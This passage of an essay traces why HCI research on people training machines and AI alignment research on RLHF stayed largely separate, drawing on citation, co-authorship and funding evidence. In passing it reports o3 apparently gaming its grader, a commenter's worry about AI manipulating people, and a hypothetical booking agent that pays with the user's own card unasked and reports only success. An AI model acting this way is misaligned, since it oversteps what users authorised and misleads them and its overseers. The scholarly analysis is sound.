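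All five HRI papers have either Anca Dragan or Dorsa Sadigh as an author. Both also co-wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a well-known 32-author review of the method's problems. Much of the contact between HRI and alignment may therefore depend on a few people who work in both. The sample could exaggerate this, however, because the first authors of all five papers have surnames beginning with B. It excludes Knox, who published at both RO-MAN and IUI, because that surname comes too late in the alphabet.

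### What researchers in each field study

Two fields can also be separate because they study different things. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed over 400 papers from HCI, natural language processing and machine learning, mostly published between January 2019 and January 2024. They compared the papers' subjects and techniques, not their reference lists. *Position* concludes from this review that HCI researchers seldom study ratings and rankings, and that machine-learning researchers make little use of HCI's more varied feedback.

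This makes the zeros in the table easier to understand. Suppose somebody at OpenAI had searched recent CHI papers for advice on how long a person can rank answers before their judgement suffers. If few HCI researchers had studied ranking, they would have found little to cite. Studies of people dragging bars on a chart or writing comments on paper would still have been relevant, but the reader would have had to work out what they implied for a labeller who could do neither.

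Shen and colleagues also object that much alignment research treats alignment as a fixed, one-way process, in which developers find out what people want and fit the system to it. They argue that people's goals change as they use AI. Kulesza and colleagues had found something similar when people sorted web pages. Shen and colleagues list implicit feedback, which people give without being asked for a judgement, among the important subjects that researchers have explored too little.

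Because the review starts in 2019, it leaves out the original work on Crayons, Sophie's Kitchen and TAMER. It is good evidence that the fields have recently studied different forms of feedback, but it can't show what happened to the earlier findings.

### Measuring separation through co-authors

A larger study would need a way to measure separation across thousands of papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025) offer one in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, although they measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They describe safety research as mainly about keeping powerful systems under control, and ethics research as mainly about fairness, accountability and present harms. None of the 12 conferences they covered is an HCI conference, so their results don't directly measure the divide between HCI and alignment.

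They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified each paper and author by the proportion of safety and ethics keywords, then built a network linking coauthors. They included only the 4,564 authors with at least two of the selected papers, to keep the network from being too sparse.

In this network, 83.1% of ties joined two people from the same group. The share was 73.5% among ties involving a safety researcher and 68.2% among those involving an ethics researcher. Both are lower than the overall share because a tie between the groups counts against each group but only once in the total. Out of 100 ties, these percentages imply roughly 47 within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between them. If people with the same numbers of ties had chosen partners without regard to field, about 51 of the 100 would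 have stayed within a group. Roytburg and Miller checked this more carefully by shuffling the labels and rewiring the network at random 1,000 times, and found that the real network was far more divided than chance would explain.

The connections between the groups also depended on relatively few papers and authors. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85% of these connections, and removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of connections within groups to 90.7%. If contact between HRI and alignment depends on a few people such as Dragan and Sadigh, a similar test should show it.

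The result depends heavily on how a study treats researchers who work in both fields. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of the authors in their network as mixed, yet the three percentages are consistent with a network of only safety and ethics researchers. A study of HCI and alignment would face the same difficulty with Knox and Cakmak. Leaving them out would make the fields look more separate than they are, and assigning each of them to one field would be rather arbitrary.

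Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because a citation is a noisy sign of whether anyone has taken in an idea. That is a good reason if the question is who works together, but researchers can also use findings from people they never collaborate with. Christiano and colleagues adapted Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's way of asking for feedback without writing a paper with them, and a co-authorship network would show no link.

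Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also studied safety and ethics, but looked at the content of papers instead. They had a language model score how far each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field. A paper scored 1 if it never addressed the other field, 2 if it mentioned or cited it only in passing, and 3 or 4 if it seriously discussed that field's positions. A separate score measured how far the paper combined ideas from both fields. On this basis, they classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged.

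They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but these scores can't show that it is deliberate. A paper on bias in loan decisions may never mention AI safety because it has no need to. Still, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when fields work side by side without engaging, one may rediscover the other's ideas without citing them. A scale like theirs would suit HCI and alignment better than a simple count of citations. The Atari paper's mention of TAMER in a list of methods would score low. A paper that changed its reward model because Knox and Stone had found that people praise too much would score high, even if it cited nothing else from HCI.

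## Why the fields stayed apart

Alignment researchers seldom cited HCI research, and their reference lists don't show why. They may not have known of it, or they may have seen no use for it. We can test the possible explanations against what passed between the fields and what didn't.

### A separation older than alignment

AI and HCI had been distant for decades before anyone used RLHF. Grudin (2009) described how this happened in *AI and HCI*. Grudin had worked as an HCI specialist in several AI groups and found the separation puzzling, since both fields study computing and intelligent behaviour.

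AI researchers wanted to build a rival to human intelligence. Their work required expensive mainframes and workstations, and most of the money came from governments, which could wait a long time for results. The HCI researchers who met at CHI wanted to improve applications that were about to reach a wide public. CHI drew on companies that needed products soon, and its researchers concentrated on machines many people could afford.

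Forecasts about AI made HCI look unimportant. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Anyone who believed that had little reason to improve screen layouts, because such a machine would soon solve any remaining design problems. In the 1980s AI researchers regularly announced that people would soon communicate with computers mainly by speech, which implied that research on other methods was largely pointless.

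The fields also competed for money and students, and in Grudin's account HCI did well when AI did badly. Around 1960, after early AI programs had disappointed, managers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory looked for new uses for two huge computers. Ivan Sutherland, a graduate student, used them to build Sketchpad, which had the first graphical user interface. In the early 1990s, after the US military had cut its support for AI, the National Science Foundation redirected much of its Human Interaction Program's budget to AI topics. The pattern rests on only a few cycles and has exceptions. For example, computer scientists began to join CHI in the mid-1980s, during an AI boom, because the Macintosh had made graphical interfaces a commercial success.

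Grudin expected the fields to converge because cheaper computing had brought machine learning to ordinary computers. They did to some extent, as CueFlik and Wekinator show. Alignment research developed several years later, and some of the forces that had kept the fields apart affected it too.

### Which forces remained after 2015

The difference in time horizons remained. Grudin observes that CHI usually takes up a technology when it first comes into wide use. Researchers had been building graphical interfaces since the early 1960s, but CHI turned to them only after the Macintosh succeeded. On this pattern, HCI researchers would have paid little attention to RLHF while it was used to train simulated robots, and much more after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Much of HCI's recent work on alignment dates from 2023 onwards, which fits. But this explains only HCI's side of the separation, because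 alignment researchers were already collecting human judgements in 2017, when the studies of Crayons, Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen had been in print for over a decade.

Separate funding seems to have mattered more than competition for money. HCI had long had public support, including a National Science Foundation programme for human-centred computing. Alignment researchers gained a philanthropic sponsor, Coefficient Giving. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it began funding AI safety in 2015, when the field was very small, and mainly supported training for newcomers and early-stage research centres. Researchers with such funding didn't have to take money from HCI or convince HCI reviewers that they knew the earlier work. This is an inference, because the letter doesn't discuss HCI.

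Hardware became a barrier again, this time because training a large chatbot takes far more computing than most university groups can afford, even though anyone with a browser can use one. HCI groups can therefore more easily test whether a new interface improves people's labels than whether those labels produce a better model. Kompatscher and colleagues could train simulated robots on the feedback from their interface, but the main result for DxHF, an interface for comparing long texts, concerned the accuracy of people's labels. Such a result would have been less persuasive to alignment researchers who wanted proof of a better language model.

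### Vocabulary and conferences

Differing names may also have kept the fields apart. Amershi and colleagues warned that they could "lead to duplicate work" and hoped that researchers would agree on a common language. One attempt at such a language that they cite describes any interactive learning system by how it divides the work between person and learner, what kinds of input the person can give, and how often the two interact.

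Differences in vocabulary explain little about which earlier work Christiano and colleagues cited in their 2017 paper. They cite Picbreeder, even though its designers used a different term, "interactive evolution". They do not cite Thomaz and Breazeal's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* or the Cobot paper *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which shared their terms. A search for "reinforcement learning" and "human" or "social" would probably have found both.

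Differences in vocabulary may explain more about why the fields stayed apart in later work on language models. Someone who wanted to know whether labellers' criteria change over time might search for "labeler drift" and not find work on "concept evolution". The problem continued even when researchers tried to bring the fields together. After a Google DeepMind team wrote in a 2024 post that AI safety could learn from HCI, one reader asked for more translation between the two fields' jargon and pointed out that the post never used the phrase "active learning".

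Separate conferences also reduced contact. Grudin notes that AI and HCI researchers did meet at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference, but that little of the work there reached either field's main conferences. In *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) list three alignment workshops held at machine-learning conferences in 2024 and describe HCI's voice as "notably absent" from that growing series. They were proposing their own workshop, so they had a reason to emphasise the gap.

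But conferences do not determine what people can read. Christiano and colleagues cite papers from both CHI and Intelligent User Interfaces, and they listed their own paper on the preprint server arXiv under human-computer interaction (HCI) as well as machine learning. The listing shows that they thought HCI researchers might be interested, but not how much HCI they had read, since adding a subject takes little effort. Conferences may have had more influence through their reviewers, since someone who reviews mainly machine-learning papers is less likely to notice that a paper lacks a study of trainers.

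### Different standards of evidence

According to Amershi and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often try to develop algorithms that work despite human error, whereas HCI researchers try to design interactions that cause less of it. RLHF contains examples of both. The 2017 method accounted for random answers, while the training OpenAI gave its labellers in 2020 is closer to HCI's approach.

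The fields also differ in what they accept as a test. Grudin calls it a central tenet of HCI that nobody can design a complex interaction from formal rules alone, so designers must always test it with people. Alignment researchers inherited machine learning's benchmarks, such as Atari scores, and often replaced people with a programmed oracle. An oracle lets other researchers repeat an experiment exactly, but it does only what its programmer wrote. An oracle in Sophie's Kitchen that rewarded every correct action would never reward an empty bowl, so experiments with it could not reveal that people use rewards to give advice.

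A machine-learning researcher who read about TAMER in 2016 could program it, run it on a game and compare its score with others. To use the finding about those empty bowls, the same researcher would have to work out what the equivalent would be when people compare video clips, recruit people and run a new study. If the study found nothing, the cause might be the new interface, the new task or the people. Amershi and colleagues describe a similar problem with interactive systems, where it is often hard to tell whether the interface, the algorithm or the combination caused a failure.

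Machine-learning researchers also had good reason to be cautious about HCI's evidence. Many HCI studies, including those of Crayons and CueFlik, involved only a handful of people. Such studies are good at revealing problems, but they can't show how common those problems will be among contractors doing a different job.

### End users, overseers and doubts about superintelligence

HCI researchers usually study someone who wants a system to do something for them, while alignment researchers often have in mind someone who must supervise a system more capable than they are. Grudin wrote in 2009 that computers pose no danger while people use them as tools and know enough about the situation to stay in charge. Much alignment research concerns what happens when that condition no longer holds.

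An exchange in 2024 shows how this difference affected how people saw HCI. In a post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, argued that HCI could contribute a lot to alignment. A commenter replied that most alignment researchers see the user interface as one of many places where an advanced AI could fail. The commenter said these researchers worry more about a system that has acquired a goal incompatible with human goals and can manipulate people to achieve it, and couldn't see how a better interface would help. Hullman answered that HCI covers far more than the interface, including what people need at every stage of design.

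The commenter was right about some failures. If a model behaves well only because it has learned what its grader rewards, as the late version of o3 seemed to, a labeller may have no way to tell from its answers. But the people who supplied the comparisons for InstructGPT were reading texts on a screen and ranking them, which is an ordinary subject for HCI. Concern about how people would oversee a future superintelligence may have led researchers to underestimate how much they could learn from studies of the users and labellers they already had.

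Alignment's association with superintelligence put off some HCI researchers. *HCC Is All You Need* (Gilbert, 2024) links the rise of the word "alignment" to "AGI and crypto researchers/enthusiasts/grifters", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. Gilbert argues that the "sensible kind" of alignment is part of human-centred computing, which includes HCI. In Gilbert's view, researchers in that field have asked for more than 40 years who a technology is for, what those people want and how stable their wishes are. Gilbert thinks alignment researchers should draw on the field's findings instead of "re-inventing them under new names".

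Gilbert's article is very short, and it backs this claim with lists of references but no example of a finding that would solve an alignment problem. The history of concept evolution gives the claim some support, since researchers studied changes in people's criteria years before language models made them important. The claim is harder to apply to the worry about hidden goals, which Gilbert sets aside.

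Grudin suggests another reason for distrust. Exaggerated forecasts attract money and students to AI, so researchers in neighbouring fields may see them as unfair competition. HCI researchers were not alone in doubting superintelligence. Grudin cites a 2009 study by the main American AI association that found almost unanimous agreement that it was not on the horizon, though that agreement has since broken down. Such doubts would explain why HCI researchers avoided alignment papers, but not why alignment researchers overlooked studies of people training machines.

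### Whether small results survive scaling

Alignment researchers may also have expected results from small experiments to become irrelevant as systems grew. Christiano and colleagues presented scale as their main contribution, and judged TAMER and COACH partly by that standard. Scale is a reasonable standard for algorithms, but findings about how people give feedback, such as their tendency to praise too much, may still hold when the agent is larger.

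A similar preference for scale affected robotics. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* argues that interest in massive, previously collected datasets is overshadowing research in which people and robots interact during learning. In the more popular approach, people demonstrate a task and the robot then learns in isolation. Because the paper promotes interactive learning, it is better evidence of how researchers in that area see their field than of the approach's merits.

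Some findings about people still held in larger systems. Positive circuits closely resembled the reward pits of the Atari games, and trainers' rising standards closely resembled the drift in the marks that labellers gave GPT-2. Other results no longer held, such as the difficulty the email classifiers of 2007 had in using written comments. The belief that larger systems make earlier work obsolete was therefore more accurate for technical limitations than for people's habits.

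### Why algorithms crossed more easily

Christiano and colleagues borrowed methods from earlier work on human feedback more readily than findings about the people who gave it.

This pattern counts against several explanations. The 2017 paper cites Knox and Stone's 2013 paper, which contains both an algorithm and findings about trainers. If unfamiliar words or an unfamiliar conference had kept Christiano and colleagues from finding the 2013 paper, they would have missed both. Competition for money and distrust of superintelligence don't explain the difference either, because neither is a reason to accept researchers' algorithms more readily than their observations.

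Standards of evidence better explain the separation. A researcher can test an algorithm from the other field on a familiar benchmark, but usually has to run a new study to learn whether that field's observations about people still hold. The focus on future overseers probably reinforced the separation, because it made observations about today's users seem temporary.

Incentives also kept the fields apart. Hullman expects machine-learning researchers to handle many questions about labelling themselves, because HCI is a large field and searching it may take longer than working out an answer. Collaboration would probably be slow and messy, while machine learning moves very fast. Hullman compares HCI researchers to a statistician who is asked for a better way to analyse some data and says the client needs different data. That may be the most valuable advice available, but it's unwelcome to a client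 who has already collected the data.

Alignment researchers also took ideas about people from fields other than HCI, so work that doesn't use HCI research may still use other research on human judgement. Hullman suspects that psychophysics, the study of how people perceive and judge stimuli, is more relevant than HCI to some questions about comparisons. Researchers in psychophysics already allow for "lapse rates", the share of trials on which someone makes a careless error. The 2017 method makes a similar assumption by allowing for random answers.

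However, the contrast between algorithms and findings may be smaller than it appears from citations. Researchers are expected to credit an algorithm they build on, but they can design around a known human weakness without mentioning it. The removal of early endings from the 2017 tasks may be an example.

### People who worked in both fields

Several researchers moved between the fields fairly easily. Horvitz presented the principles behind LookOut at CHI in 1999 and later became president of the American AI association. After TAMER, Knox took a postdoctoral position at MIT, where he led what he describes as the first course on interactive machine learning. He later took a research post on self-driving cars and became interested in how a car could learn the way people want it to drive.

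On his Future of Life Institute profile page, Brad Knox writes that this led to his current work on alignment. That work found that some published reward functions for self-driving cars would rank a car that crashes 4,000 times more often than a drunk American teenager above one that safely declines to drive. Knox has also studied whether a system can infer rewards from people's facial expressions.

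Knox describes these questions as "too interdisciplinary for most technical alignment researchers". He also says that most computer scientists make mathematically convenient assumptions about people without questioning them. Knox has an interest in presenting his own approach as unusual, but his successors were still using simulated judges in 2018, nine years after TAMER's early experiments with trainers, which is consistent with what he says. His case also suggests that one well-connected researcher can sustain work on a subject in two fields without changing the habits of researchers in either.

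### The 2019 call for social scientists

Some alignment researchers argued that their own field lacked the necessary expertise. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) starts from the plan to teach AI systems human values by asking people many questions. If people always answered accurately, only machine learning problems would remain, but people have biases and limited knowledge, and their answers depend on how the question is asked. For example, people may give a worse answer to "Do you prefer A or B?" than to the same question accompanied by a good argument.

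Their main example is debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a person decides which gave the more useful and truthful information. Asked where to go on holiday, for example, one system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A person who could not have thought of these points can still judge them. But debate might worsen the decisions of a judge who welcomes arguments that fit a prejudice. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some level of ability and harms those below it, though they call this only an intuition.

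The language models of 2019 were too weak to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters. They describe this as a version of HCI's "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person operates what appears to be a working machine, except that everyone would know the debaters were people. This let researchers study the human side before the technology was ready, which was almost the opposite of assuming that small experiments would become irrelevant.

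"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" said that most safety researchers' background in machine learning was not enough for experiments with people, and asked for help from experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, social psychology, neuroscience and law. It didn't list HCI, though it had just borrowed one of the field's methods. This suggests that Irving and Askell saw HCI as a source of techniques rather than as a field that already studied people teaching machines.

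The call had some practical results. *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists to work on these experiments full time. Several OpenAI researchers had helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences and were still meeting the participants. The announcement describes plans, so it doesn't show how many people OpenAI eventually hired. Three years later, InstructGPT's researchers still regarded the design of feedback interfaces as an open problem.

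Work at Google DeepMind looks more like what Irving and Askell had wanted. In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) describes joining the company's AGI safety and alignment team from cognitive science, after studying how people learn to exploit loopholes. A child told to leave nothing on the floor, for example, might pile every toy on the bed. In a post later that year, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues wrote that deciding when to trust a person or an AI, and how to help people without making them too dependent, were fundamentally questions for HCI, psychology and several other fields. They had widened their team's expertise for that reason.

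The team then tested these questions on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). They found that combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. An AI assistant also made people more accurate, but people relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

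This result supports the worry that labellers who see a system's prediction may accept it too readily. The alignment researchers borrowed an interface and also measured how it changed people's judgement, as HCI researchers would. There is no evidence that the 2019 call led DeepMind to do this work. By then, AI systems' answers were becoming harder to check, which gave DeepMind a strong reason of its own to do it.

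### Renewed contact since 2023

HCI researchers began to use the word "alignment" for problems they already studied. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) divides a person's use of an AI system into three stages. The person and the system have to agree on what the system should do, how it should do it, and whether the result is right. If someone asks a coding assistant for a to-do app, the assistant might first describe the features it plans to include, then name the libraries it will use, and finally let the person try the app safely.

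Terry and colleagues draw on both literatures and point out shared ideas, such as the difficulty of writing a complete specification. But they deliberately focus on helping end users steer a model during use, rather than on training it. They also leave out deceptive AI and most other safety questions. This makes their subject manageable, but someone training a reward model will find little direct advice about what to do differently.

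Joint meetings followed. Shen and colleagues report that a 2025 workshop on "bidirectional" alignment, in which people and AI adapt to each other, received over 100 submissions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A session at CHI the same year filled its room with more than 100 people. Shen and colleagues planned a three-hour workshop for CHI 2026. Its organisers included staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Brad Myers, who had long studied programming by example, the tradition from which interactive machine learning grew. *Position*, the review that Shen's group had begun in 2024, also appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Several well-known HCI researchers co-wrote it.

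A separate two-day workshop in September 2025 brought together 70 people from 43 institutions to discuss flexible teams of people and AI systems (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026, *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*). These numbers show that many researchers wanted to meet, but not what anyone did differently afterwards.

The most recent HCI work still concentrates on use after training. In *SPEAR*, Long and Chilton (2026) add two questions to Terry's three: what an agent should remember about a user, and how users should adjust their trust as they learn what it can do. In one example, an agent booking a flight finds that a company account has expired, pays with the user's own saved card, and reports only that the flight is booked. The agent may have been quite certain that the user wanted the flight, so Horvitz's rule would have favoured acting unless someone had counted the harm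 of using the wrong card. Long and Chilton argue that such decisions should depend on what the user has authorised as well as on uncertainty.

HCI researchers now read and cite the main alignment papers, including the 2017 paper and InstructGPT. But they cite them mainly to describe the approach they want to move beyond. These citations connect the two literatures without changing how either field works.

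### Effects on how laboratories train models

Danqing Shi's *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* is closer to the training process. It follows feedback through four design choices: which outputs to sample, how to present them so people can take them in, how to let people explore them, and what form people's answers should take. The paper compares six interfaces on these choices. The three from well-known RLHF projects, including InstructGPT, have no interactive display, while the three newer research interfaces do.

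Shi argues that alignment researchers usually treat the interface as an implementation detail. InstructGPT partly supports this criticism, but it also shows that interface choices could affect training. Its labellers ranked several answers at once because this produced comparisons faster. Comparisons from the same ranking are closely related, and the reward model overfit when it was trained on them as separate examples. Without help from the HCI conferences, the researchers connected this problem to the ranking format and changed the training procedure to process comparisons from the same ranking together.

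There is little sign that the newer interfaces have changed how leading laboratories train models. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) considers three dominant methods: RLHF, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (which uses written principles), and direct preference optimisation (which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model). In all three, alignment is still something developers do to a model, while the newer HCI work is mostly about how the model and its user interact.

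The renewed contact has therefore mainly produced HCI papers and meetings so far. DeepMind's research on assisting raters is the clearest exception, although its published results don't show whether the company uses the method to train its released models. Laboratories disclose little about their labelling tools, so they may have adopted more from HCI than outsiders can see. They are in the best position to find out whether redesigning the labelling interface is worthwhile, because they can afford to train two otherwise identical language models, one on labels from an ordinary interface and the other on labels from a redesigned one, and compare them.
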